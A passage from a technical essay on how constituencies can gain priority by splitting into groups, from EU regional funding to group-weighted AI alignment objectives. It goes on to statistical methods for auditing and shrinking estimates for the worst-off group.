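The direction of the effect is clear, but the percentages are only a rough guide to its size. The estimates for the old borders come from a 2019 report by the European Court of Auditors, which used draft rules. Zdražil and Kraftová consider the later changes minor, usually a few percent, but Poland's whole gain is only a few percent. The three gains add up to about €5 billion. If the other countries shared that loss evenly, each would lose about 2% of its allocation. Slovenia's allocation fell by 22% and the Netherlands' by 25%, so something other than the new borders must have mattered too. The simplified formula gives a gain of about €3.1 billion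 over seven years for Pest, against the recorded €2.4 billion, and about €5 billion for Poland, against €2.1 billion.

### Why the boundary rules didn't stop it

EU rules already limited how countries could redraw their regions. A country could change its boundaries at most once every three years. Each region had to be an existing administrative unit or a group of neighbouring units, and a country's regions had to average between 800,000 and 3 million people. A change that didn't follow from an administrative reform also had to reduce the variation in population among all the EU's regions. Creating a region also costs money because the country has to supply statistics for it, including figures for past years, as The Pudding's *Why Budapest, Warsaw, and Lithuania split themselves in two* explains.

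These rules exist mainly to keep statistics comparable, and none of them covers how a new boundary changes the allocation of money. The population variation test may even favor a country that wants to split a large region, since splitting often makes region sizes more alike. Zdražil and Kraftová tried similar splits on paper for Bulgaria, Romania, Latvia and Estonia, and all four passed that test. Only Estonia failed the size rule, with an average of 660,000 people per region. Because the size rule applies to the average, Romania could create a region of about 500,000.

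Other countries noticed, and Croatia redrew its regions in 2021. Its officials said openly that they wanted more EU money, and a Bulgarian minister gave the same reason for considering a change.

The splits are reasonably defensible, because Pest's GDP per person was 56% of the EU average and the old boundary hid that. But GDP counts output where people work, so someone who lives in Pest and commutes to Budapest adds to Budapest's output and to Pest's population. The figure exaggerates how poor Pest's residents are. The defence would also be stronger if Hungary had to spend the extra money in Pest.

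### Is anyone doing this in AI training?

There seems to be no documented case of a constituency deliberately splitting itself to gain priority in AI training. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, observed that few working AI systems combined the values of many people, and that those were mainly for research. A constituency therefore had little to gain by splitting. Annotators also rarely choose the groups that a developer sorts them into. The lack of cases is thus weak evidence about what would happen if a widely used system let organizations register as groups.

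Three other kinds of manipulation resemble splitting but need different remedies.

Population weights neutralize clones but give no protection against false identities. If A's 5,000 members register 5,000 invented people, A's population weight rises from one half to two thirds. As an extreme case, Baum suggests that if AI systems themselves ever had a say, someone could gain influence by copying the software onto more hardware.

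People can manipulate a maximin objective without splitting a group, by lying about their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves with a small example that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, meaning that someone can gain by lying. Two people judge two answers. The first person values the answers at ½ and ¾, and the second person values them at ½ and 3/8. If both are honest, maximin picks the first answer, which gives each of them ½. If the first person pretends to get nothing from that answer, its lowest reported value drops to 0, against 3/8 for the second answer, so maximin switches. The liar's welfare rises from ½ to ¾, and the honest person's falls from ½ to 3/8.

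The same paper shows that, with k people, any method that prevents such lies entirely (a "strategyproof" method) can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. Such a method has to follow one fixed person, choose between two fixed answers, or pick at random among rules of those kinds. The paper's alternative, based on medians, only limits the gain from lying. That limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person supplies, provided that the system can adjust each feature of its answers independently of the others.

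Strategyproofness doesn't prevent splitting, however. If the rule takes the median over groups and A makes up fifty of the fifty-one, A decides the outcome even when every group reports honestly. Splitting also works under random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen participant and is the main example of a strategyproof rule in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). A's chance of being chosen is 50 in 51 if the rule draws a group at random, compared with one in two if it draws a person. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) comes closer to what is needed, with a condition that ties the most a group can achieve by manipulation to its share of the population. But the condition covers only one group acting alone, and fragments of a single constituency are likely to coordinate.

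Cloned responses are near-copies among the answers that people compare. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), they matter because standard reward learning behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Adding copies of an answer that loses badly to a rival therefore raises the rival's score. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, a language model played annotators with different tastes who compared descriptions of Paris. Standard reward learning rated descriptions about romance highest at first, but rated descriptions about art highest after the researchers added near-copies.

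Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles, and in the Paris experiment the ratings barely changed. The researchers don't claim to know how common the problem is in practice. Sharing weight among near-copies could also work for groups of people.

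### Rules about who may form a group

A designer can fix the list of groups before any data arrive. This stops people from searching the scores for a fragment that did badly by chance and then asking for it to be treated as a separate group. It doesn't stop them from using what they already know. Hungary, for example, knew without new data that Budapest was richer than Pest. Fixing the list also doesn't help if it already contains fifty clones. Real minorities that nobody had thought of have to wait for the next revision. A designer can reduce this harm by monitoring new groups immediately but delaying their effect on priorities.

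Verified membership means checking that members exist and belong where they say they do. It is the natural remedy for false identities, but it doesn't stop real people from rearranging themselves. Checks also burden honest people, a problem Zumer and colleagues study for estates, where claimants pay to prove their claims. Under proportional division with two claims of 2 and an estate of 2, proving one more euro of a true claim brings in only about 25 cents. If the proof costs more than that, an honest claimant gives up part of the claim. The best rule they find for N claimants keeps everyone truthful as long as proving a true claim costs at most 1/N of its value and making a false one costs at least 1 − 1/N. With 51 claimants, honest proof can cost no more than about 2% of the claim. The same trade-off applies to group membership, though the numbers don't carry over because membership isn't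 a sum of money. People who would have to document a disability or an immigration status may prefer not to register.

Limits on redrawing groups work only if they address the gain from splitting. The EU restricted the timing, size and shape of new regions, but none of these limits removed the reason to split. A designer could instead calculate the allocation under the old and new lists, and require an independent reason for any change that benefits its proposers. Dividing every other constituency by the same rule, the check described earlier, would also help. For grants, the designer can require that the money reach the fragment whose low score attracted it.

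Deliberate splitting relies on the fragments wanting the same change, so the designer can counter it by merging groups with similar preferences. If fifty fragments give nearly the same answers, the designer can treat them as one group, and the split gains nothing. This is probably the most direct defence against clones, but it has two weaknesses.

People with the same preferences can have very different welfare. The 100 members of A whose true average is 3 may want what everyone else in A wants but get less of it. Merging by preference alone would hide them again, so a designer should merge groups only when both their preferences and their welfare are similar.

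Fragments can also pretend to differ. Lying about something important is risky, because the system may give them what they asked for, but they could invent disagreements about things they don't care about. In an example from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one person claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which moves the system from an excellent answer to one that is nearly worthless on average. A designer who merges groups should therefore compare them on the choices that affect the policy rather than on every survey question.

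All these rules bind the people who apply for separate standing, but the designer also has interests. Baum likens a designer choosing how to combine people's values to a politician drawing electoral districts, and points out that a designer can pick a defensible method for an indefensible reason. The population can't settle the choice of method by voting, because someone first has to decide how to count the votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends choosing the incentives, the sampling and the aggregation rule together, with manipulation in mind. Publishing the list of groups and the reasons for each boundary before training starts would at least let outsiders check whether the designer followed the same rules as everyone else.

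## Testing whether the worst-off group is really worse off

Outsiders can use a published list of groups to check how the designer drew the boundaries, but the list doesn't show whether the worst-scoring group really fares worse or only scored worse. An auditor can test this in four steps. The third step requires people whose scores nobody has looked at, so the auditor should set some people aside before starting.

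### Step 1: compare weight shares with population shares

Dividing each constituency's share of the weight by its share of the people takes minutes and shows who gains from the objective as written. With fifty clones, equal group weights and p = −1, A has 98% of the weight and half the people, a ratio of 1.96. B's ratio is 0.04.

A ratio above 1 isn't a fault in itself, because the objective is meant to favour people who are badly off. The auditor should therefore recalculate the shares with population weights and the same exponent, which removes the effect of counting groups. A's ratio then drops to 1. The minority of 100 whose true average is 3, when listed as a separate group, still has a ratio of 2.8 because its welfare is low.

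Group DRO changes its weights during training, so the auditor should average them over the whole run instead of reading off the last step.

This step fails if the auditor doesn't know which groups belong together, because fifty associations with unrelated names each have a modest share. It also gives little information about exact maximin, which puts all the weight on A's lowest fragment whether that fragment is unlucky or really badly off.

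### Step 2: merge the suspected fragments

List A as one group again and recalculate everyone's weight from the same scores. If the fragments are clones under equal weights, A's share falls from 98% to 50%. Under population weights with p = −1, it hardly moves. A large movement means that A's priority depends on how someone divided it. (For a trained model this is only a first approximation, because the model would have learned differently from the merged list. A full check requires training it again.)

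A large change after merging doesn't prove that the split was unjustified. Under maximin, merging cuts A's share from nearly 100% to about half whether its lowest fragment was an unlucky clone or a half of A that truly averages 4.

Coarse groups can hide large differences in a model's accuracy. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 when they grouped the images by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and camera position. When a clustering program sorted the same images into 15 groups, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, with significant differences in 11 of the 15. An auditor who merged those clusters back into the usual categories would have missed most of these differences.

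The cluster at 0.61 needs careful interpretation, though. The model labelled almost every image in it as an enlarged heart, so it caught 98% of the true cases but correctly cleared only 2% of the others. The clustering program used the model's predictions as an input, which made a cluster like this likely.

### Step 3: measure the lowest group again on new people

The test is to sample new members of the group that came last and calculate their average. The errors that put a clone in last place won't recur in a new sample, so its average should return to about 5, while a fragment that truly averages 4.8 should stay near 4.8.

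An auditor should judge the new score on its own, not by how far it has moved from the old one, because real shortfalls also shrink on retesting. The fragment at 4.8 comes last only if it scores below all 49 clones, which usually happens when its own error is also negative. In the cases where it comes last, its first score averages about 4.71 and its second averages 4.80.

The test is simple because the auditor has now named one group in advance. With 100 new people, the standard error is 0.1, and an average below 4.84 would arise by chance only 5% of the time if the fragment's true average were 5. A fragment whose true average is 4.8 falls below that cutoff in 64% of samples. With 400 new people, the cutoff rises to about 4.92, and the same fragment falls below it about 99% of the time. This is often the cheapest way to settle a dispute, because all the new interviews go to one group.

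If nobody can recruit new people, the auditor can rank the groups on half the data and test the lowest-ranked group on the other half. Each group then has only 50 people in each half, so the standard error rises to 0.14 in both.

Statistical corrections can also adjust the original estimate for the way the group was chosen. *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022) applies one to people taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Mid-risk women had the largest estimated effect on diabetes among the five groups that remained after high-risk women were set aside. The correction reduced that estimate from 0.11 to 0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.27. Such corrections are imperfect. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* reports that its method removes most of the exaggeration, but the remainder can be about as large as the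 standard error.

Retesting with new people can't reveal a fault that affects both samples. For example, if a survey question is badly translated for one fragment, that fragment will score low every time.

### Step 4: shuffle people among the groups

The auditor can also measure directly how low the lowest group average falls when group membership is unrelated to scores. To do this, the auditor randomly reassigns everyone to groups of the original sizes, records the lowest group average, and repeats the process several thousand times. The share of shuffles with a lowest average at or below the real one is the estimated probability of seeing such a result by chance.

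A formula gives nearly the same answer for fifty clones of 100 people each. A single clone's measured value is at least d points too low with probability Φ(−d/0.1), where Φ is the normal distribution function, so the lowest of the fifty is at least d points too low with probability 1 − (1 − Φ(−d/0.1))^50.

| Distance below the true average | Probability for one group named in advance | Probability for the lowest of fifty clones |
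|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.4% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 27% |
| 0.30 | 0.13% | 7% |
| 0.35 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.003% | 0.2% |

A lowest score of 4.78 is therefore expected by chance, while 4.60 would be very surprising. An auditor who tested the lowest group as if it had been chosen before the scores were seen would call 4.78 significant, although half of all samples from identical groups contain a group scoring at least that low. To keep false alarms to 5%, the auditor should call the lowest score significant only if it is at least about 0.31 below average.

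A fixed cutoff can't replace this calculation, because the right cutoff depends on group size. For B, with its 5,000 people, the same standard gives a cutoff of about 0.04. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, tried a common rule that flags a group as unfairly treated if its rate of favourable decisions differs from everyone else's by more than ten percentage points. When they trained and tested a model on 20 random divisions of some criminal justice data, the rule flagged one small group in roughly half of them. In census data, it missed a statistically significant gap for a large group.

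Plain shuffling can also mislead, because it assumes that groups with the same average are alike in every other respect. Suppose individual scores in the lowest fragment have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, so that the standard error of its average is 0.2. That fragment alone then has a 2.3% chance of averaging at least 0.4 too low. This is more than ten times the probability that shuffling gives, because shuffling spreads the fragment's unusually variable members over all the groups.

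DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated two groups of 200 people with the same true rate of missed cases, 10%. One group contained about 160 real cases and the other about 40. A permutation test set to find a false difference between the groups 5% of the time found one 12% of the time, because each shuffle evened out the number of cases and made the comparison look more precise than it was.

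They fix this by dividing each difference by its own standard error (studentizing) before comparing it with the shuffled ones, which reduced false alarms to 4.9%. For fifty fragments, the auditor would calculate how many standard errors each one lies below the average and use the largest of those figures, in both the real and the shuffled data.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built this test into *meval*, a free toolbox for medical imaging that lets users set a minimum group size and adjusts for the number of groups tested. When they applied it to a model that classifies skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups, but the model's ability to rank malignant lesions above benign ones did not. They attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to how common malignant lesions were in each group. A significant shuffle test therefore shows that the scores differ, but the auditor still has to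 judge whether the score measures what matters to the group's members.

Some auditors want to identify all the badly-off groups, not just test the worst-off one. For this, *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms.

### Measuring how much all the groups differ

The four steps focus on one group, but designers also choose between models using summary figures, such as the gap between the best and worst groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the usual summaries exaggerate the differences between groups. It examines six: the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest group scores, the largest and mean distances from the average, the variance, and an inequality index from economics.

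For the measures based on distance, the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Errors can push a group away from the average in either direction, and the absolute value counts both as distance, so they don't cancel. The variance allows an exact result. If K groups have true scores μ_k and measured scores Y_k with standard errors σ_k, then

expected variance of the Y_k = variance of the μ_k + (1/K) Σ σ_k².

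The last term is the average squared standard error. The true variance among A's fifty clones is zero, but their measured averages have an expected variance of 0.1² = 0.01, so the groups typically appear to differ by 0.1.

Lum and colleagues checked all six measures by simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, spaced the groups' true performance evenly between a lower limit and 90%, and repeated each case 1,000 times. Every measure was too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. If true accuracy is 90% in every group, the variance formula gives an apparent between-group standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points with five groups and 5.2 points with 150. A model can therefore look more unfair across forty languages than across fifteen age bands only because there are more languages.

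The formula also supplies the remedy, which is to subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance:

corrected variance = variance of the Y_k − (1/K) Σ σ̂_k².

Here σ̂_k is the estimated standard error. Statisticians have used this estimator since Cochran proposed it in 1954. When the estimate is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero.

The bootstrap, the usual way to find a margin of error for the corrected figure, can be unreliable. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the people in each group and recalculates the figure each time. In simulations with 100 groups, its 95% intervals never contained the true variance when all the groups were equal.

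The reason is that the measured scores already contain one round of chance error, and resampling adds a second. For a proportion such as accuracy, the error variance of a resampled score is

2μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k − μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k²,

or nearly twice the usual μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k. The ordinary correction removes only one of the two rounds. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the larger quantity, estimated from each resample, which they call a double correction. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which a 95% interval contained the truth.

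| Group sizes and true performance | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The first two rows exceed 95%, probably because the true variance is zero and estimates cannot be negative, so an interval can miss in only one direction.

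They then tried the method on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared its performance across five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test data. Without correction, the intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age in the share of high earners the model identified. With the double correction, both intervals included zero, so the data are compatible with no difference, though they don't rule one out.

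The correction weakens in the smallest groups. It estimates a group's squared standard error as Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k, which is zero whenever the model is right about everyone in the group or wrong about everyone. This always happens in a group of one, so the correction subtracts nothing where the error is largest. Many combinations of race and age in the census data have only one member.

A test based on the corrected variance is also better at detecting small differences across many fragments, while a test based on the lowest score is better at detecting one fragment far below the rest. Suppose half of A's fifty fragments truly average 4.9 and the other half 5.1. With false alarms held to 5%, the variance test detects this about 98% of the time and the lowest-score test 38%. If instead one fragment averages 4.6 and the rest average 5, the lowest-score test detects it 83% of the time and the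 variance test about 43%. An auditor of a maximin objective needs the lowest-score test most, but should run both.

### Very small groups in clinical audits

In recent medical studies, groups quickly become too small to judge. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* considers a model for acute kidney injury. A standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients for this model, but a random sample of 511 would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

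The test sets in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* contained only 9 to 13 diabetic patients over 50. The share of these patients that the model identified had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across five divisions of the data. A method intended to narrow the gap between age groups narrowed it in three of the five divisions, widened it in one and left it unchanged in one. The average improvement was 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

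Standard formulas for significance can also be unreliable for small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, looking for groups of patients in which one model performed much better than the other. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no true difference, the procedure reported one 60.6% of the time. Its results came close to the theory only at about 200 patients per group.

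Adu Bonsu also checked whether a ranking of 158 patient groups held up on separate data, and found almost no rank correlation (0.03). That figure somewhat overstates the instability, because one ranking combined the models' disagreement with the groups' death rates while the other used disagreement alone. Even so, the ranking is a poor basis for deciding which group comes last.

Results can be clear for larger groups. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* flagged five groups in another intensive care audit without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The intervals for its smaller groups overlapped the overall result. But for the 1,840 patients aged 80 or older, the model scored 0.853 on a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, against 0.897 overall, and the upper end of the interval was 0.875. That gap would probably still be statistically significant after an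 adjustment.

Most developers don't get far enough in testing subgroups to face these problems. Only 14% of 545 studies validating commercial AI products for radiology reported results by sex, age or race, according to *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*.

### Missing a shortfall that is real

Guarding against false alarms makes real shortfalls harder to detect. The table gives the probability of detecting a fragment's true shortfall, with false alarms held to 5% in each column.

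| True shortfall | Tested as one of fifty, 100 people each | Tested alone on 100 new people | Tested alone on 400 new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 26% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A shortfall of 0.2 is a fifth of the person-to-person standard deviation, which could matter a good deal to the people affected. The test across all fifty fragments fails to detect it six times out of seven. For that test to detect it 80% of the time, each fragment would need about 385 people, or about 1,540 for a shortfall of 0.1.

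Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system turns down 90% of all people, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them turned down, before the auditor can conclude that the system disadvantages it. In Adu Bonsu's data, 75% of the groups defined by one attribute had enough patients for a reliable test. The share fell to 31% for combinations of two attributes and to none for combinations of three.

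An audit that finds no significant disparity is therefore ambiguous. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (*KAISEN*, 2026) list three possible explanations: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. They recommend reporting, with every result, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. In their simulated patient data, error rates differed by up to 11 percentage points between age groups, but the difference was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest reliably detectable gap was 33 points, so the result is almost no evidence about whether the model treats age groups equally.

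That figure is only a rough guide. By the same calculation, 12 of the 15 attributes tested had too little data to detect the gaps observed, yet seven of those 12 had significant gaps for all 16 diseases. The calculation uses the smallest group for each attribute, but the largest gap may be between bigger groups.

The test's mistakes matter more when a training method acts on its results automatically. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a penalty that applies almost entirely to disparities too large to attribute to chance. On a credit data set with about 16 training examples per group, the method kept prediction error at about 0.53 even when the penalty was strong. Without the significance threshold, the error rose to 0.69, the same as predicting a 50% chance for everyone. The paper acknowledges that training does little to correct a real disparity in a small group if the test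 can't confirm it.

Splitting a constituency can make its disadvantage harder to detect. Suppose the true average is 4.9 throughout constituency A and 5 in constituency B. If A is tested as one group, its shortfall is about seven standard errors, and any reasonable test would find it. If A is divided into fifty fragments, each has a shortfall of only one standard error, and the test across all fifty would usually detect at most one of them. An auditor should therefore test whole constituencies as well as their fragments.

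Showing that a group is not much worse off requires a different test. The auditor first chooses the largest acceptable shortfall, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to bound the shortfalls of many groups at once, so an auditor can certify some groups as adequately served and flag others. Certification takes a lot of data. If the acceptable shortfall is 0.2, a fragment of 100 people that scores 4.95 fails even when tested alone, because its true average could plausibly be as low as 4.79. Certifying all fifty clones together would typically require about 700 people in each.

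## Making small-group estimates steadier

A training objective needs a number for every group, including groups too small to test, but a significance test gives only a yes or a no. Shrinkage can steady these numbers by pulling each group's measured average towards a wider average, with a stronger pull for groups with smaller samples. It needs no new data, but it makes small groups that really are badly off look better off than they are. Collecting more data avoids that bias but costs more.

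### Shrinkage step by step

1. Estimate the between-group variance, τ², with the corrected variance from the previous section.
2. For each group, calculate the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), where n is the number of people sampled from it and σ²/n is its squared standard error.
3. Keep that fraction of the group's distance from the wider average, and drop the rest.

The fraction is the share of the variation in measured averages that comes from true differences rather than chance.

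Suppose the true averages of A's fifty fragments vary around 5 with a standard deviation of τ = 0.05. With 100 people in each fragment, τ² is 0.0025 and σ²/n is 0.01, so the fraction is 0.2. The lowest measured average will typically be about 0.25 below 5, and shrinkage reduces that gap to 0.05. The expected true average of the lowest-scoring fragment is also 0.05 below 5. So if τ is right and the differences are roughly normal, the designer does not need to correct further for having picked the lowest score.

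Shrinkage cuts the typical error of a fragment's estimate from 0.1 to 0.045. But using A's average for every fragment would already cut it to 0.05, so the separate scores add very little for fragments of this size.

People in a fragment that really is far below the rest lose out. If the fragment's true average is 0.3 below 5, it will appear to be only about 0.06 below.

| People sampled from the group | Fraction kept | A true shortfall of 0.3 appears as |
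|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

Shrinking equally large fragments towards the same average doesn't change their order, so under maximin, shrinkage matters mainly between groups of different sizes. If A's fragments are clones and the designer uses τ = 0.05, the lowest one usually appears about 0.04 below average instead of 0.22. Shrinkage leaves B with 93% of its distance from the average, so B has an even chance of coming last once its true average is about 0.05 below the overall average, instead of 0.22. This helps B a lot, but if B is 0.07 below average, it will now usually appear worse off than a fragment that is truly 0.3 below.

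The designer also has to estimate τ², and fifty small fragments don't give a precise estimate. In this example the typical error is about 0.0025, as large as τ². In roughly one sample in six, the estimate is zero or negative, and shrinkage then gives every group the same score.

A single very badly-off group can instead push the estimate of τ² up. If one fragment consists of the 100 people whose true average is 3 and the other 49 are clones, τ² is about 0.078 and the fraction rises to 0.89. The minority's estimate keeps most of its shortfall, but the clones' estimates also keep 89% of their chance errors. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible assumption, the regularized horseshoe prior, under which most groups barely differ but a few may differ a lot. It pulls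 small deviations almost to zero and leaves large ones mostly unchanged.

### What to shrink towards

The wider average could be that of the whole population, the constituency or a set of similar groups. Suppose the true average is 4.9 throughout A and 5 in B, so that the population average is 4.95. If the designer pulls everyone towards 4.95 and keeps a fifth of each fragment's distance, A's fragments appear at about 4.94 and B at just under 5. This almost halves the gap, even though the 5,000 scores from A establish it very clearly. Pulling the fragments towards A's own average instead preserves the gap.

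That choice has a drawback, because it treats a minority inside A as if it resembled A. It assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the data, nobody could tell from the groups' labels which ones would deviate most. Wolbers and colleagues consider this more plausible among the levels of one attribute, such as regions, than across a mixture of sexes, regions and risk categories. They suggest leaving a group unshrunk if there is a strong advance reason to expect it to differ, as there might be in a drug trial for a group defined by the molecule that the drug targets. A designer could do the same for a minority with a documented history of poor service.

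Pulling a small group's estimate towards the average for similar groups is often a good compromise. If students with disabilities do badly across a whole state, pulling one school's group towards the statewide average for students with disabilities keeps the disadvantage visible, whereas pulling it towards the school's average would hide it. But two equally large groups in one school with identical scores can then get different estimates because they belong to different categories, and a small group that does unusually well for its category has its estimate lowered.

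### Hiding a minority by adding clones

Shrinkage creates a new way to misuse a split because τ² depends on which groups are on the list. Clones don't truly differ from one another, so adding them lowers τ², which strengthens the shrinkage for every group, including the real minorities.

Suppose the population also contains ten minorities outside A and B, with 100 people sampled from each. Their true averages have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A and B both average 5.

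| How the designer lists A | Groups on the list | τ² | Fraction a minority keeps | A minority's true shortfall of 0.3 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 12 | 0.075 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 50 clones | 61 | 0.015 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 500 clones | 511 | 0.0018 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

With 500 clones of ten people each, the estimate of τ² is also very noisy. It is zero or negative nearly 40% of the time, and all differences then disappear.

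Under exact maximin, the minority with a shortfall of 0.3 would often still rank last, because shrinkage pulls the tiny clones' estimates toward the average even more strongly. The minority loses priority when the size of its shortfall matters, as it does under a finite exponent, under a rule that helps only groups at least 0.1 below average, or in competition with a large group. B would need a true shortfall of about 0.27 to rank below this minority before A splits, but only about 0.05 after A splits into 500.

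This doesn't directly give A more priority, and A's fragments lose most of the advantage they had from chance error. A benefits only if it receives the resources that the minorities lose.

An obvious fix is to estimate τ² across constituencies, counting A once however many fragments it has. This restores the fraction of 0.88 in the example, but it requires knowing which fragments belong together and having enough constituencies to measure how much they differ. It can also produce badly wrong estimates. In the original two-constituency example, A and B both average 5, so the variance between constituencies is zero, and shrinkage based on it would move every group's estimate to 5, including that of the 100 people in A whose true average is 3.

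It is better to adjust the estimates at two levels. The designer pulls each fragment's estimate towards its constituency's average, by an amount that depends on the variance among that constituency's fragments, and separately pulls the constituencies' estimates towards the population average. Cloning A can then obscure only minorities inside A. This limits the damage, but those minorities may have had no say in the split.

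The designer could instead weight each group by its number of people when calculating τ². A minority then keeps 45% of its shortfall whether A is listed as one group or several. But small groups count for less from the start, as they do with population weights in the objective.

A designer can also fix the amount of shrinkage in advance. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) measures whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable for different groups, and it keeps the fraction n/(n + λ) of each group's deviation, with λ set by the user. This matches the usual formula when λ = σ²/τ², so λ = 400 corresponds to τ = 0.05. Splitting a group can't change a λ chosen beforehand, but the designer then assumes how much groups differ instead of measuring it. Setting λ from data collected before anyone knew the rule seems safest where people can influence the list.

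### What shrinkage does to the group that looks worst

Wolbers and colleagues compared shrinkage methods on simulated clinical trials, where the true effect in every subgroup is known. They simulated 1,000 trials per scenario. In the two most relevant scenarios, the drug works well overall but does little or nothing in one subgroup. In the first, each trial has 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups, and the outcome is the time until the disease progresses. In the second, each trial has 500 patients and 15 subgroups, and the outcome is a continuous score.

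"One-way" methods shrink the subgroup estimates for one attribute at a time, while "global" methods handle all the attributes in a single model. The ranges in the table cover three strengths of shrinkage. A positive bias means the drug looks worse in the subgroup than it is. Coverage is how often a 95% interval contains the true value.

| | No shrinkage | One-way | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to progression** | | | |
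| Ranks the truly worst subgroup last | 51% | 63–67% | 65% |
| Bias, worst-looking subgroup | +0.29 | −0.06 to +0.11 | −0.08 to −0.03 |
| Coverage, worst-looking subgroup | 81% | 91–93% | 89–92% |
| Bias, truly worst subgroup | 0.00 | −0.22 to −0.09 | −0.24 to −0.19 |
| Coverage, truly worst subgroup | 95% | 82–93% | 73–81% |
| **Continuous score** | | | |
| Ranks the truly worst subgroup last | 70% | 77–79% | 89–90% |
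| Bias, worst-looking subgroup | +0.13 | −0.03 to +0.06 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Coverage, worst-looking subgroup | 85% | 91–93% | 90–93% |
| Bias, truly worst subgroup | 0.00 | −0.11 to −0.03 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Coverage, truly worst subgroup | 94% | 88–94% | 86–91% |

Shrinkage removes most of the exaggeration in the estimate for whichever subgroup looks worst, and it gives more reliable intervals. It also ranks the truly worst subgroup last more often, which a maximin objective requires. But for the subgroup that truly is worst, the unshrunk estimate is unbiased and the shrunk one is too optimistic. The biases in the first scenario are on a logarithmic scale, so a bias of −0.24 makes a drug with no effect in that subgroup look as if it slows progression by about 21%.

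The global methods do well in the second scenario partly because they also adjust for patients' other characteristics, which is separate from shrinkage. When Wolbers and colleagues added the same adjustment to the one-way methods, those methods ranked the right subgroup last 87% to 89% of the time.

The subgroups here are also much larger than A's fragments. The smallest contains 15% of the patients in the first simulation and at least 25% in the second. The results support some shrinkage, but they don't show how it performs across hundreds of tiny groups.

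The amount of shrinkage can change the conclusion. In a trial with 1,202 lymphoma patients, the new treatment reduced the rate of progression or death by 34% overall. In the low-risk subgroup, which had only 40 such events, the unshrunk estimate was a 17% increase, with an interval from a 37% reduction to a 119% increase. The shrunk estimates ranged from an 11% to a 32% reduction, depending on the method and its settings. Nobody knows the true figure, so a designer should report estimates from several settings rather than just one.

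### School ratings in Pennsylvania and New Jersey

US states have to identify schools where particular groups of students do badly. Because small groups' results fluctuate from year to year, states ignore groups below a minimum size, which ranges from 10 to 30 students (Rosendahl and Gill 2024, *A Solution for Promoting Accuracy and Equity in Measures of School Performance*). Two studies tested whether shrinkage, called Bayesian stabilization in both, would let states include smaller groups.

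The Pennsylvania study used the share of students who reached the state's standard in English and mathematics from 2015–16 to 2018–19, for eight groups in each school. *Illuminating School Performance Measures* (Forrow, Gill and Starling, 2023), a blog post by the study's researchers, reports that with stabilization the state could lower its minimum group size from 20 students to 10 and still have more reliable figures than before. At the lower minimum, 61% of schools would report on at least one more group. The number of multiracial students included would rise by 43%, and the numbers of Asian students and English learners by 16% each.

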